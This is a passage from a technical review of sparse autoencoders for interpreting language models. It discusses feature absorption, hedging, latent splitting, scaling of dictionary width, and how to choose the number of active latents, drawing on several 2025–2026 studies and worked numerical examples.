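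Let the parent direction be (1, 0) and the child direction (0, 1). The token "snake" then has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). The degree of absorption is a number δ between 0 and 1. The parent's latent has encoder direction (1, −δ) and decoder direction (1, 0), while the child's has encoder direction (0, 1) and decoder direction (δ, 1). There are no biases. On "snake", the two activations are 1 and 0 for every δ. On "short", they depend on δ:

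| δ | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Reconstruction | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) + (0.5, 1) = (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) + (1, 1) = (1, 1) | 1 |

If 20% of tokens contain only the parent feature and 5% contain both the parent and child features, the average L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 0.20 + 0.05 × (2 − δ). The penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ rises from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Full absorption (δ = 1) also lowers the firing frequency of the parent's latent from 25% to 20%, although the parent feature still occurs in 25% of tokens.

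The child's decoder direction gets longer as δ rises, which many training recipes don't allow. If all decoder directions have unit length, the sum of activations on "short" still falls steadily as δ rises, but from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of their limited number of active latents to represent something else. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on synthetic data as well as in L1 SAEs.

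Absorption is less complete when the parent feature's strength varies. In synthetic data with this variation, the parent's latent still fired on tokens with the parent and child features both at full strength, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent didn't fire at all.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a more general condition for an ideal L1 dictionary whose activations need not come from a simple encoder. An optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that fires only when another particular latent is active, unless the two have the same direction. Splitting and absorption both remove these nested pairs by making the latents mutually exclusive. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, none of the 14 million pairs formed from about 3,700 active latents violated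 the condition on the kind of text used for training. Because the training objective would remove nested latents, their absence is poor evidence that a language model lacks nested features.

#### An absorbed letter in Gemma

In a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the classifier's direction.

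Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the language model uses this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero made the model much less confident that "short" starts with S. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. Reading only the passages on which latent 6510 fires would not reveal the exception.

### Absorption rates by width and L0

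To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. They trained a linear classifier on the language model's activations to detect the first letter.
2. They identified the latent or group of split latents that best tracked the letter.
3. They collected tokens that the classifier got right but on which all of these latents were silent.
4. They estimated how much each remaining latent contributed to the model's answer. They counted an absorption if one latent contributed far more than any other and pointed at least slightly in the classifier's direction.

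For each letter, the absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the classifier detects. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs on layers 0 to 17, the rate was higher at a width of 65,000 than at 16,000, and at low L0 than at high L0. Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other language models. The rates varied widely between letters.

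These rates are probably underestimates, because the procedure ignores cases where the parent's latent fires weakly or where several latents share its role. It also covers only spelling, and it stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another token. Still, the rates vary with width and L0 as the proof would suggest. A wider SAE has more latents for specific words, and a lower L0 increases the benefit of using one fewer active latent.

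The same change appears in a small language model trained on children's stories. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes an SAE with 300 latents, one of which fired on female words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

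Their Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent this, because a general latent in one of the smaller nested dictionaries can't rely on specific latents outside that dictionary to cover its exceptions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing the loss from that of a BatchTopK SAE to that of a Matryoshka SAE lowered the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 in both cases. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE, but explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%.

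### Feature hedging

A narrower SAE has less absorption, but it has another problem, feature hedging, in which a latent includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Suppose 30% of tokens have the activation (1, 0), with only the parent present, and 10% have (1, 1), with both parent and child. An SAE has a single latent, with the same unit direction for its encoder and decoder and no biases.

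If the latent points along the parent direction, (1, 0), it reconstructs the first kind of token perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on the second, so the average error over all tokens is 0.10. The best direction, about (0.96, 0.29), has an error of 0.08 on the first kind and 0.45 on the second, which gives an average of 0.07. This blend has a lower error than the true parent direction and the same L0, because it fires on the same tokens.

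Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, plotted the loss for these frequencies and found that it was lowest at a blend, both with and without an L1 penalty. Hedging can also occur between features that are not nested. When two features were negatively correlated, the latent for one included a negative component of the other. When they were positively correlated but not nested, a strong enough L1 penalty could prevent hedging, because the blend would fire on extra tokens.

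Hedging and absorption have different causes and leave different traces:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features involved | Parent and child, each with a latent | Correlated features, one without a latent |
| Effect on the parent's latent | Negative child component in the encoder only | Positive child component in both encoder and decoder |
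| Worse when the SAE is | Wider | Narrower |

#### Measuring hedging in language models

If an existing latent includes part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part. *Feature Hedging* measures this change. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million. They then compared the original latents' decoder directions in the two versions, measuring only the part of the difference that lay in the space spanned by the 64 new latents. They subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

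In tests on Gemma-2-2B with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much greater at 4,096 latents and below than in wider SAEs, and it never reached zero. A very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a small width did. When a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents, it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. Of the existing latents, one for the "rel" attribute, which often appears in such links, lost the largest component in the new latent's direction.

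The measure is less exact than the example. Adding 64 latents enlarges the narrowest SAE by 50% but the widest by only 0.1%, so some of the decline with width may come from the smaller relative change. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because learned latents tend to point in directions where activations vary most, and ordinary changes during training may also tend to lie along those directions. The positive result at 65,536 latents is therefore less convincing than the large difference between narrow and wide SAEs.

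The first levels of a Matryoshka SAE are effectively narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight of these levels in the loss so that hedging and absorption would partly cancel. When each level's weight was about 0.75 times that of the next larger level, several benchmark scores were better than those of both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE. Both problems remained, and a single set of weights can't always balance them for every feature.

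### Novel latents and replacements

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* introduces stitching, which sorts all the latents of a larger SAE by inserting them into a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. A latent that lowers the error adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it a novel latent. A latent that raises the error duplicates information that the smaller SAE already represents, so it can only replace existing latents. The paper calls this a reconstruction latent.

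Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used decoder similarity instead. On GPT-2 small, adding a latent from the larger SAE tended to reduce the error if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and tended to increase the error if any similarity was above 0.7. To swap in the more similar latents, they linked all pairs above the threshold and exchanged each connected group as a whole. Two new latents might replace one old latent, or three might replace two.

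When the width doubled from 768 to 1,536, 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43%) were novel and 879 (57%) were replacements. One novel latent fired on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between the two SAEs. Swapping in the replacement latents accounted for the rest and almost always reduced L0.

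Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above the threshold, so about 6% would count as novel without any increase in width. This is far below 43%, so the increase in width must account for most of the novel latents. The exact share is less certain because it depends on the threshold and the widths compared. Bussmann and colleagues summarise the same work as finding that about a third of latents are novel when the dictionary doubles in size. For two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, a threshold of 0.4, not 0.7, best separated helpful from redundant latents.

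Both the recovery view and the pragmatic view predict novel latents, but the replacement latents are harder to explain under the recovery view if they keep splitting as the dictionary grows.

### Breaking latents into parts

Some replacement latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, suggesting that they might be combinations of those latents. To test this, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on the language model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction.

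The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports, references to Ireland and words that start with R. A language model used descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents to choose the latent's own description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

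The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from one of these SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in the large SAE can therefore be described roughly as combinations of latents from a smaller one, but this description is incomplete because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

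These combinations may not reflect how the language model itself represents "Einstein". If a latent has absorbed "starts with E", its decoder direction includes the direction for that feature, and a meta-SAE would then find it as a part. Results for Matryoshka SAEs support this explanation. Bussmann and colleagues found that, for dictionaries of 36,864 latents, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK decoder directions but 42% in Matryoshka ones, so at least some of the shared structure depends on the SAE's training loss.

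### How a larger dictionary allocates its latents

If some new latents find new features and others divide old ones, the number of features found depends on how an SAE allocates its latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, adapt a model that Ari Brill developed for the scaling of neural networks. It ranks features from the most to the least common and makes two assumptions:

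- The frequency of feature *i* is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), so a larger α means that features become rare more quickly.
- With *n* latents assigned to a feature, the loss on that feature is proportional to *n*^−β. A larger β means that the loss falls faster as latents are added.

The model also assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The loss is then a sum over features, and the best allocation of *N* latents solves

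$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots} \sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. The benefit of one more latent, *βp*ᵢ*n*ᵢ^−(1+β), must therefore be the same for every feature that has latents. Solving for *n*ᵢ gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

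Let *D* be the number of features found. The rarest of these has about one latent, so *n*ᵢ = (*D*/*i*)^γ, and adding up all the latents gives

$$N = D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows like *D*^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The total number of latents is then approximately *D*/(1−γ), so the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 1, γ is 0.75, and a very large SAE finds about one feature for every four latents.

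If α is above β, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. The width then grows like *D*^γ, so *D* grows only like *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Multiplying the width by 10 multiplies the number of features found by about 10^0.75 ≈ 5.6, and multiplying the width by 1,000 multiplies the number by about 178.

In this second example, the SAE needs about 33,000 latents to find 1,000 features. It allocates them very unevenly, with 10,000 for the most common feature, about 22 for the hundredth most common and one for the thousandth. Nearly all of the latents divide common features more finely, and a count of live latents would be about 33 times the number of features.

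A single feature whose loss keeps falling as it gets more latents can greatly reduce the number of features an SAE finds. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where only the most common feature behaved this way and each of the others needed just one latent. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

### Which case real SAEs are in

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because neither exponent is known for a real language model. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 at a width of 16,000 and −0.57 at 32,000, from which they estimated an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their own model is −(1+α), so these figures would put α between about −0.4 and −0.3. Taken literally, a negative α would favour the case in which discovery keeps pace with width.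 The evidence is weak either way, because splitting and absorption change how often latents fire, so latent frequencies may differ greatly from feature frequencies.

The value of β depends on the shape of the features. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic manifolds and measured how the loss fell as they added latents. For hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same strength, β was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had learned one latent for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative direction. The same happened with ReLU and JumpReLU.

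The simple encoder is a likely reason for the difference. A latent can cover a small patch of a hollow sphere by firing only when the activation's component in its direction exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it fires within about 26° of its direction at strength 1, within about 63° at strength 2, and never at strength 0.5. One threshold therefore can't select the same patch at every strength. Since real features probably vary in strength, Michaud and colleagues regard this as the strongest argument against runaway division of manifolds.

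They also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope, because many latents on a small manifold should have nearly parallel decoder directions. They found no large group of such latents. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined further, with 262,000 latents, the neighbour was dead in every case. This is evidence against crowding on curves and other low-dimensional shapes, but it is less informative about higher-dimensional manifolds, where thousands of latents can fit without being nearly parallel.

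Even if SAEs do not crowd onto manifolds, splitting can continue for other reasons. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature, which excludes absorption and combinations of features. Dorrell finds that without this restriction, a wide enough ideal L1 dictionary gives a separate latent to every direction in which an activation lies, measured from the decoder bias. As in the earlier example of a feature in a plane, a latent that points straight at an activation has a lower penalty than two perpendicular ones. It also reduces the length of the error from 0.71λ to λ/2, because the penalty shrinks the activation of one latent instead of two. Further latents keep helping until no activation has an error longer than λ/2.

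In a language model, almost every token has its own direction, so this limit is far beyond any practical width. The result concerns the best possible solution without a simple encoder, which real SAEs may never approach. Still, the result shows that the L1 objective itself does not limit the dictionary to the true number of features.

### When counts level off

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, report a case in which a count did level off as the dictionary grew. They trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. They then trained L1 SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on the hidden activations. The count levelled off with an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more. At 0.01 it kept growing over the whole range, and at 10 the penalty suppressed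 most features.

Bereska and colleagues count "effective features", *F*, rather than live latents. They calculate each latent's share of the total activation and apply to these shares the formula that Gerasimov and colleagues used for effective rank. Three latents with equal shares give *F* = 3, while shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give 2.8. Weak or rare latents add little to *F*, so it can plateau while the number of rare latents grows. For one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active but *F* was only 5,600. *F* also rises whenever activity spreads over more latents, so its growth under a weak penalty does not necessarily come from splitting, although Bereska and colleagues interpret it that way.

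The result may not carry over to language models, because the three small parity tasks have a limited number of features to find and the widest dictionary had only 1,024 latents. In Gemma Scope, sparser SAEs had more splitting and absorption, so a stronger sparsity constraint did not keep features from dividing.

#### Comparing networks under one recipe

Bereska and colleagues accept that absolute counts depend on the SAE, but argue that comparisons between networks remain valid if all the SAEs have the same configuration. Some evidence for this comes from 100 small synthetic models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, where *F* had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from each model's weights. The correlation stayed high for most L1 coefficients and dictionary sizes, but fell when either was very large.

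Using the same configuration for two networks ensures that a difference between them isn't caused by the researcher treating them differently, but the configuration may still affect one network more than the other. Suppose network A has 10,000 features that always take one latent each, and network B has 2,000 features that an SAE can split into as many as 20 latents each. A configuration that prevents splitting finds 10,000 latents for A and 2,000 for B. One that allows full splitting, in a wide enough dictionary, finds 10,000 for A and 40,000 for B. The two configurations rank the networks in opposite orders, even though each comparison uses the same configuration for both networks.

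Such a reversal could not appear in the synthetic models, because all their features were single directions. The same L1 coefficient, λ, can also have different effects on two networks. An L1 SAE misses features with a strength below λ/2, so at a fixed λ it misses more features in a network whose activations are smaller overall. A difference in counts is more likely to reflect a difference between the networks if the same network has the higher count across a range of widths and sparsity levels, with activations scaled to a common size.

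## Whether there is a correct sparsity level

Besides the width, researchers choose how many latents may fire on each token. Most treat this number, L0, as a free choice. They train SAEs at several values, plot the reconstruction error against L0, and pick a point where both are acceptably low. When they compare two designs, they prefer the one with the lower error at the same L0.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and *k* = 64, on the grounds that this setting reconstructs the activations well and keeps L0 bounded. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tunes existing SAEs, uses their L0 as its target, and compares results by the lowest error reached at each L0 (the Pareto front). *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) plots the same kind of front for a weather-forecasting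 network, with *k* from 16 to 256.

This practice assumes that any reasonably small L0 is as valid as another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue instead that each SAE has a correct L0, and that at other values its latents point in the wrong directions.

### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso begin their argument with synthetic data, where the number of active features is known. The smallest dataset has five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of samples. On average two are present at once, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a positive correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on these data because BatchTopK accepts fractional values of L0.

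With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. A second SAE started from the correct solution but was trained with an L0 of 1.8. During training, its latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no components of one another.

When feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the extra component was negative. Uncorrelated features did not mix. Mixing grew as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features. The negative case matters for language models because most concepts rarely occur together. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter". The decoder bias probably causes these negative components. It can add a little of feature 0 to every sample, which latents for features that seldom occur with feature 0 must then subtract.

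Mixing features in a latent lowers the reconstruction error, as an example with two features shows. Suppose the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) each occur alone in 20% of samples and together in another 20%, and an SAE can use only one latent per sample. With the correct latents, the error is 0 when one feature occurs alone and 1 when both occur, so the average over all samples is 0.20. If the first latent points along (0.85, 0.53) instead, the error is 0.28 on the first feature alone and 0.11 on the pair, and the average falls to 0.08.

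Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, in a two-feature case like this one, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. Some small step towards mixing always reduces the error, so a better starting point cannot prevent the problem. Narrow dictionaries cause hedging in a similar way, but in this case every feature has its own latent.

In the two-feature example, the average sample contains 0.8 features, which is below the limit of one, but plain TopK still encourages mixing because some samples contain two. TopK applies its limit to every token separately, so this can happen even when *k* is above the average number of features. The idea of a single correct L0 therefore fits BatchTopK and JumpReLU better than TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately, but they expect it to behave like BatchTopK.

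### Why the usual curve rejects the correct dictionary

The larger synthetic dataset has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature is present in about a third of samples and the rarest in 5%, and the true L0 is 11. An SAE with 50 latents learned every feature when its L0 was 11. When its L0 was 5, every latent was affected, and the latents for common features were affected most.

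Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built the correct SAE by hand, using the true features as its encoder and decoder directions, and also limited it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 samples, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with its mixed latents.

At this L0, the correct dictionary must leave out more than half of the features in a typical sample, and it loses everything they contributed. The trained SAE recovers part of this loss because each mixed latent also adds some of the features that usually occur with its own. A researcher comparing the two on a sparsity–reconstruction curve would see that the trained SAE has a much lower error at the same L0, and would reject the dictionary that has all 50 features right.

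The correct dictionary had higher reconstruction error than the trained SAE whenever L0 was below 11. At 11, the trained SAE learned the same features as the correct dictionary, so a wrong dictionary would not look better on the curve. Reconstruction error is therefore misleading only when L0 is too low, but nobody knows where that range ends for a language model.

### Too many active latents

An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, although many others were still correct. When an SAE can use more latents than necessary, several dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly. Suppose each sample contains either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the SAE may use two latents. Latents along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) reconstruct (1, 0) exactly, with activations of 1.04 and 0.21. Many other pairs of directions would reconstruct the data equally well, so the loss does not favor the correct pair. This may contribute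 to the lower agreement between seeds that Gerasimov and colleagues found at larger *k*.

Training can undo the errors caused by too high an L0 more easily than those caused by too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs for 30,000 steps and changed L0 gradually over the first 25,000. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a low L0 pushes latents into a local minimum that is hard to leave, while a high L0 exerts no comparable pressure.

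JumpReLU SAEs partly avoided the problem on these data. Their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients, although no one had set 11 as a target.

### Estimating the correct L0 from the decoder

For a language model, researchers need a measure that doesn't require the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average similarity between an SAE's own decoder directions:

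$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

The sum runs over all pairs of the *m* latents. If two latents both contain some of feature 0, they point in more similar directions than they should, and *c*dec rises. For example, three latents that match three perpendicular features have a *c*dec of 0. If the second and third latents each gain 0.3 of the first feature, the three cosines are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.08, and *c*dec is 0.22.

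On the 50-feature data, *c*dec was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions and so could not all be perpendicular.

They also use a related diagnostic that projects activations onto the decoder directions and plots the distribution of the values. On most tokens, a pure latent's feature is absent and the features present are nearly perpendicular to it, so the projection is close to zero. A mixed latent picks up positive and negative amounts of many features, which widens the peak around zero.

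Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.017, so a low *c*dec does not show that an SAE has learned anything. The score is useful for comparing SAEs that differ only in L0. The comparison depends on the true features being nearly perpendicular. If a language model gives related concepts similar directions, a good dictionary should reproduce that similarity, and the lowest *c*dec could occur at the wrong L0.

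The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data and expected them to learn the 25 most common features. An average sample contains 7.6 of those features. The latents were purest near an L0 of 7.6, and *c*dec was lowest there, although some hedging remained. A wider SAE should have a higher correct L0, because it has latents for more of the features in each sample.

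### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

To test the idea on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. They gave each SAE 32,768 latents, trained it on 500 million tokens of the Pile, and used three seeds for each L0. They compared *c*dec with sparse probing performance on more than 100 tasks.

On Llama, *c*dec had a clear minimum, as in the synthetic data. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Both curves had an elbow at an L0 of about 200, just before the steep rise towards low L0. Sparse probing performance also peaked there.

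This is higher than common practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked through the public SAEs on Neuronpedia, an online collection, and found that an L0 below 100 is very common, even for large models. Most of the SAEs in the seed comparisons described earlier also had an L0 below 100.

The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that a very low L0 is harmful. A larger L0 could also raise the probe's performance by giving it more active latents to choose from, without making any single latent purer, but that would not explain why performance falls beyond the peak. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the match is weaker at high L0 and that *c*dec is better at ruling out clearly wrong values than at finding the best one. They recommend using *c*dec alongside other tests.

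#### One value for all latents

A further experiment on layer 12 of Gemma, with 1 billion training tokens, suggests that a single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the projections formed a wide peak around zero, as one would expect from mixed latents. At 200 the peak was much narrower. At 750 it was narrower still, but a large hump of projections also appeared above 10.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750 some latents had become purer and others more mixed, so that L0 was too low for some and too high for others. This would favour JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, and on this layer JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high. But the shape of a histogram is indirect evidence, because it does not show which latents are mixed or what they contain.

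### Precision and recall in SynthSAEBench

The 50-feature data are much simpler than a language model's activations. *SynthSAEBench*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is a larger test with known features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, generated as follows:

1. Each feature has its own frequency. A few are very common and most are rare, with base probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%.
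2. Features have weak random correlations.
3. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A child can be present only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be present at a time. A child also tends to be stronger when its parent is.
4. An activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant.

The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the language model has features. An average sample contains 34 features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each.

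They treated each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to its decoder direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. In an invented example, a feature occurs on 100 tokens:

| L0 | Latent fires on | Correct firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
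| Low | 60 tokens | 57 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 95 tokens | 85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| High | 130 tokens | 95 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

In the real SAEs, recall also rose and precision fell as L0 increased. The best L0 therefore depends partly on how the SAE will be used. Finding every token where a concept occurs requires high recall, while interpreting a latent from the tokens it fires on requires high precision.

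The best average F1 at any setting was about 0.88, from Matryoshka SAEs, while linear classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 for later experiments because it suited most designs. This is below the 34 features in an average sample, as expected from their argument about narrow SAEs.

The benchmark results also confirm that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while learning poor features. With stronger correlations between features, explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, while F1 fell slightly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to overlap between feature directions, which a more flexible encoder can exploit. When they squeezed the features into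 fewer dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

### Raising *k* on GPT-2

Evidence from paraphrased text points towards a lower L0. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the sensitivity of latents, meaning how often a latent that is active on a text remains active on a paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that the meaning was the same.

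Researchers often raise width and *k* together, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. Huang and colleagues therefore trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with every combination of three widths and three values of *k*, using three seeds for each. The table gives the average sensitivity of latents with a firing frequency between 0.5% and 5%, which they call rare. The figure for each width is averaged over all values of *k*, and the figure for each *k* over all widths.

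| Choice | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising *k* from 32 to 128 reduced sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while sensitivity differed by at most 1.9 points across the three widths. Reconstruction improved over the same range. At the largest width, the mean squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89.

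Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to crowding around the TopK cutoff. As *k* grows, the latents just above and just below the cutoff have more similar scores, so a small change in wording can swap them. The share of texts with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff rose from 10% to 27% and then 54%. In one example with *k* = 128, the last latent selected fell from 128th to 155th place after a paraphrase. In the group of latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out of the top 128 after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest above it.

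#### Which activations the study used

The SAEs were trained on activations from single tokens, but Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity by averaging the activations over all the tokens of a text, up to 64, and giving the SAE this average as a single input.

Averaging over a text's tokens weakens features that appear on only some of them. A feature with strength 1 on one token out of 50 has a strength of 0.02 in the average, while a feature present on every token keeps its full strength. An averaged text can therefore contain many weak features, and more features may fall near the SAE's cutoff than on a single token.

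One of the paper's control tests suggests that this matters. In the SAEs with 12,288 latents and *k* = 128, rare latents that were active on a text were also active on 69% of paraphrases of that text and 45% of paraphrases of unrelated texts. Latents that fire on at most 5% of tokens would not normally be expected to respond to almost half of unrelated texts. Researchers normally use an SAE on single tokens, where the fall of 14.8 points may be smaller or larger.

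#### What a fall in sensitivity means

If the dictionary stayed the same, raising *k* would lower the cutoff, and already active latents would be further above it. The extra instability would come from weaker firings that a smaller *k* would have excluded. Suppose 30 firings each survive a paraphrase 80% of the time, and a larger *k* adds 30 weaker ones that survive 30% of the time. The average falls from 80% to 55%, although none of the original firings has become less reliable. Huang and colleagues retrained the SAE for each *k*, so its latents may also have changed, but average sensitivity can't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of adding weaker firings.

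An SAE with higher sensitivity is not always better either. With 12,288 latents and *k* = 128, sensitivity fell from 0.793 after 200,000 training tokens to 0.585 after 10 million, while the reconstruction error improved from 1.51 to 0.88. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, a latent for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase replaces that word.

They also trained SAEs with an extra loss that keeps active latents ranked above their competitors when the text is paraphrased. On texts not used to tune the loss, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 and left reconstruction almost unchanged. But in the control test, activity rose by 6.5 points on true paraphrases and 5.5 points on unrelated ones, so most of the gain came with a general rise in activity.

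The "rare" group excludes the rarest latents. In the widest SAEs at *k* = 128, roughly 8,800 of about 11,900 live latents fired on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, so they fell outside all the reported groups. The unstable latents of Gerasimov and colleagues also fired too rarely, on average, to be counted in these groups.

The small effect of width is also less certain than the averages suggest. Across the three widths, sensitivity at *k* = 128 averaged 0.497, but the main experiment reports 0.585 for the widest SAE at that *k*, from five seeds. If that figure also holds in the comparison of widths, the two narrower SAEs averaged only about 0.45, and *k* mattered more for them than for the widest one. A check on Gemma-2-9B does support a small effect, since increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 at *k* = 64 lowered sensitivity only from 0.672 to 0.647. Huang and colleagues tested *k* separately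 from width only on GPT-2.

### Whether the results conflict

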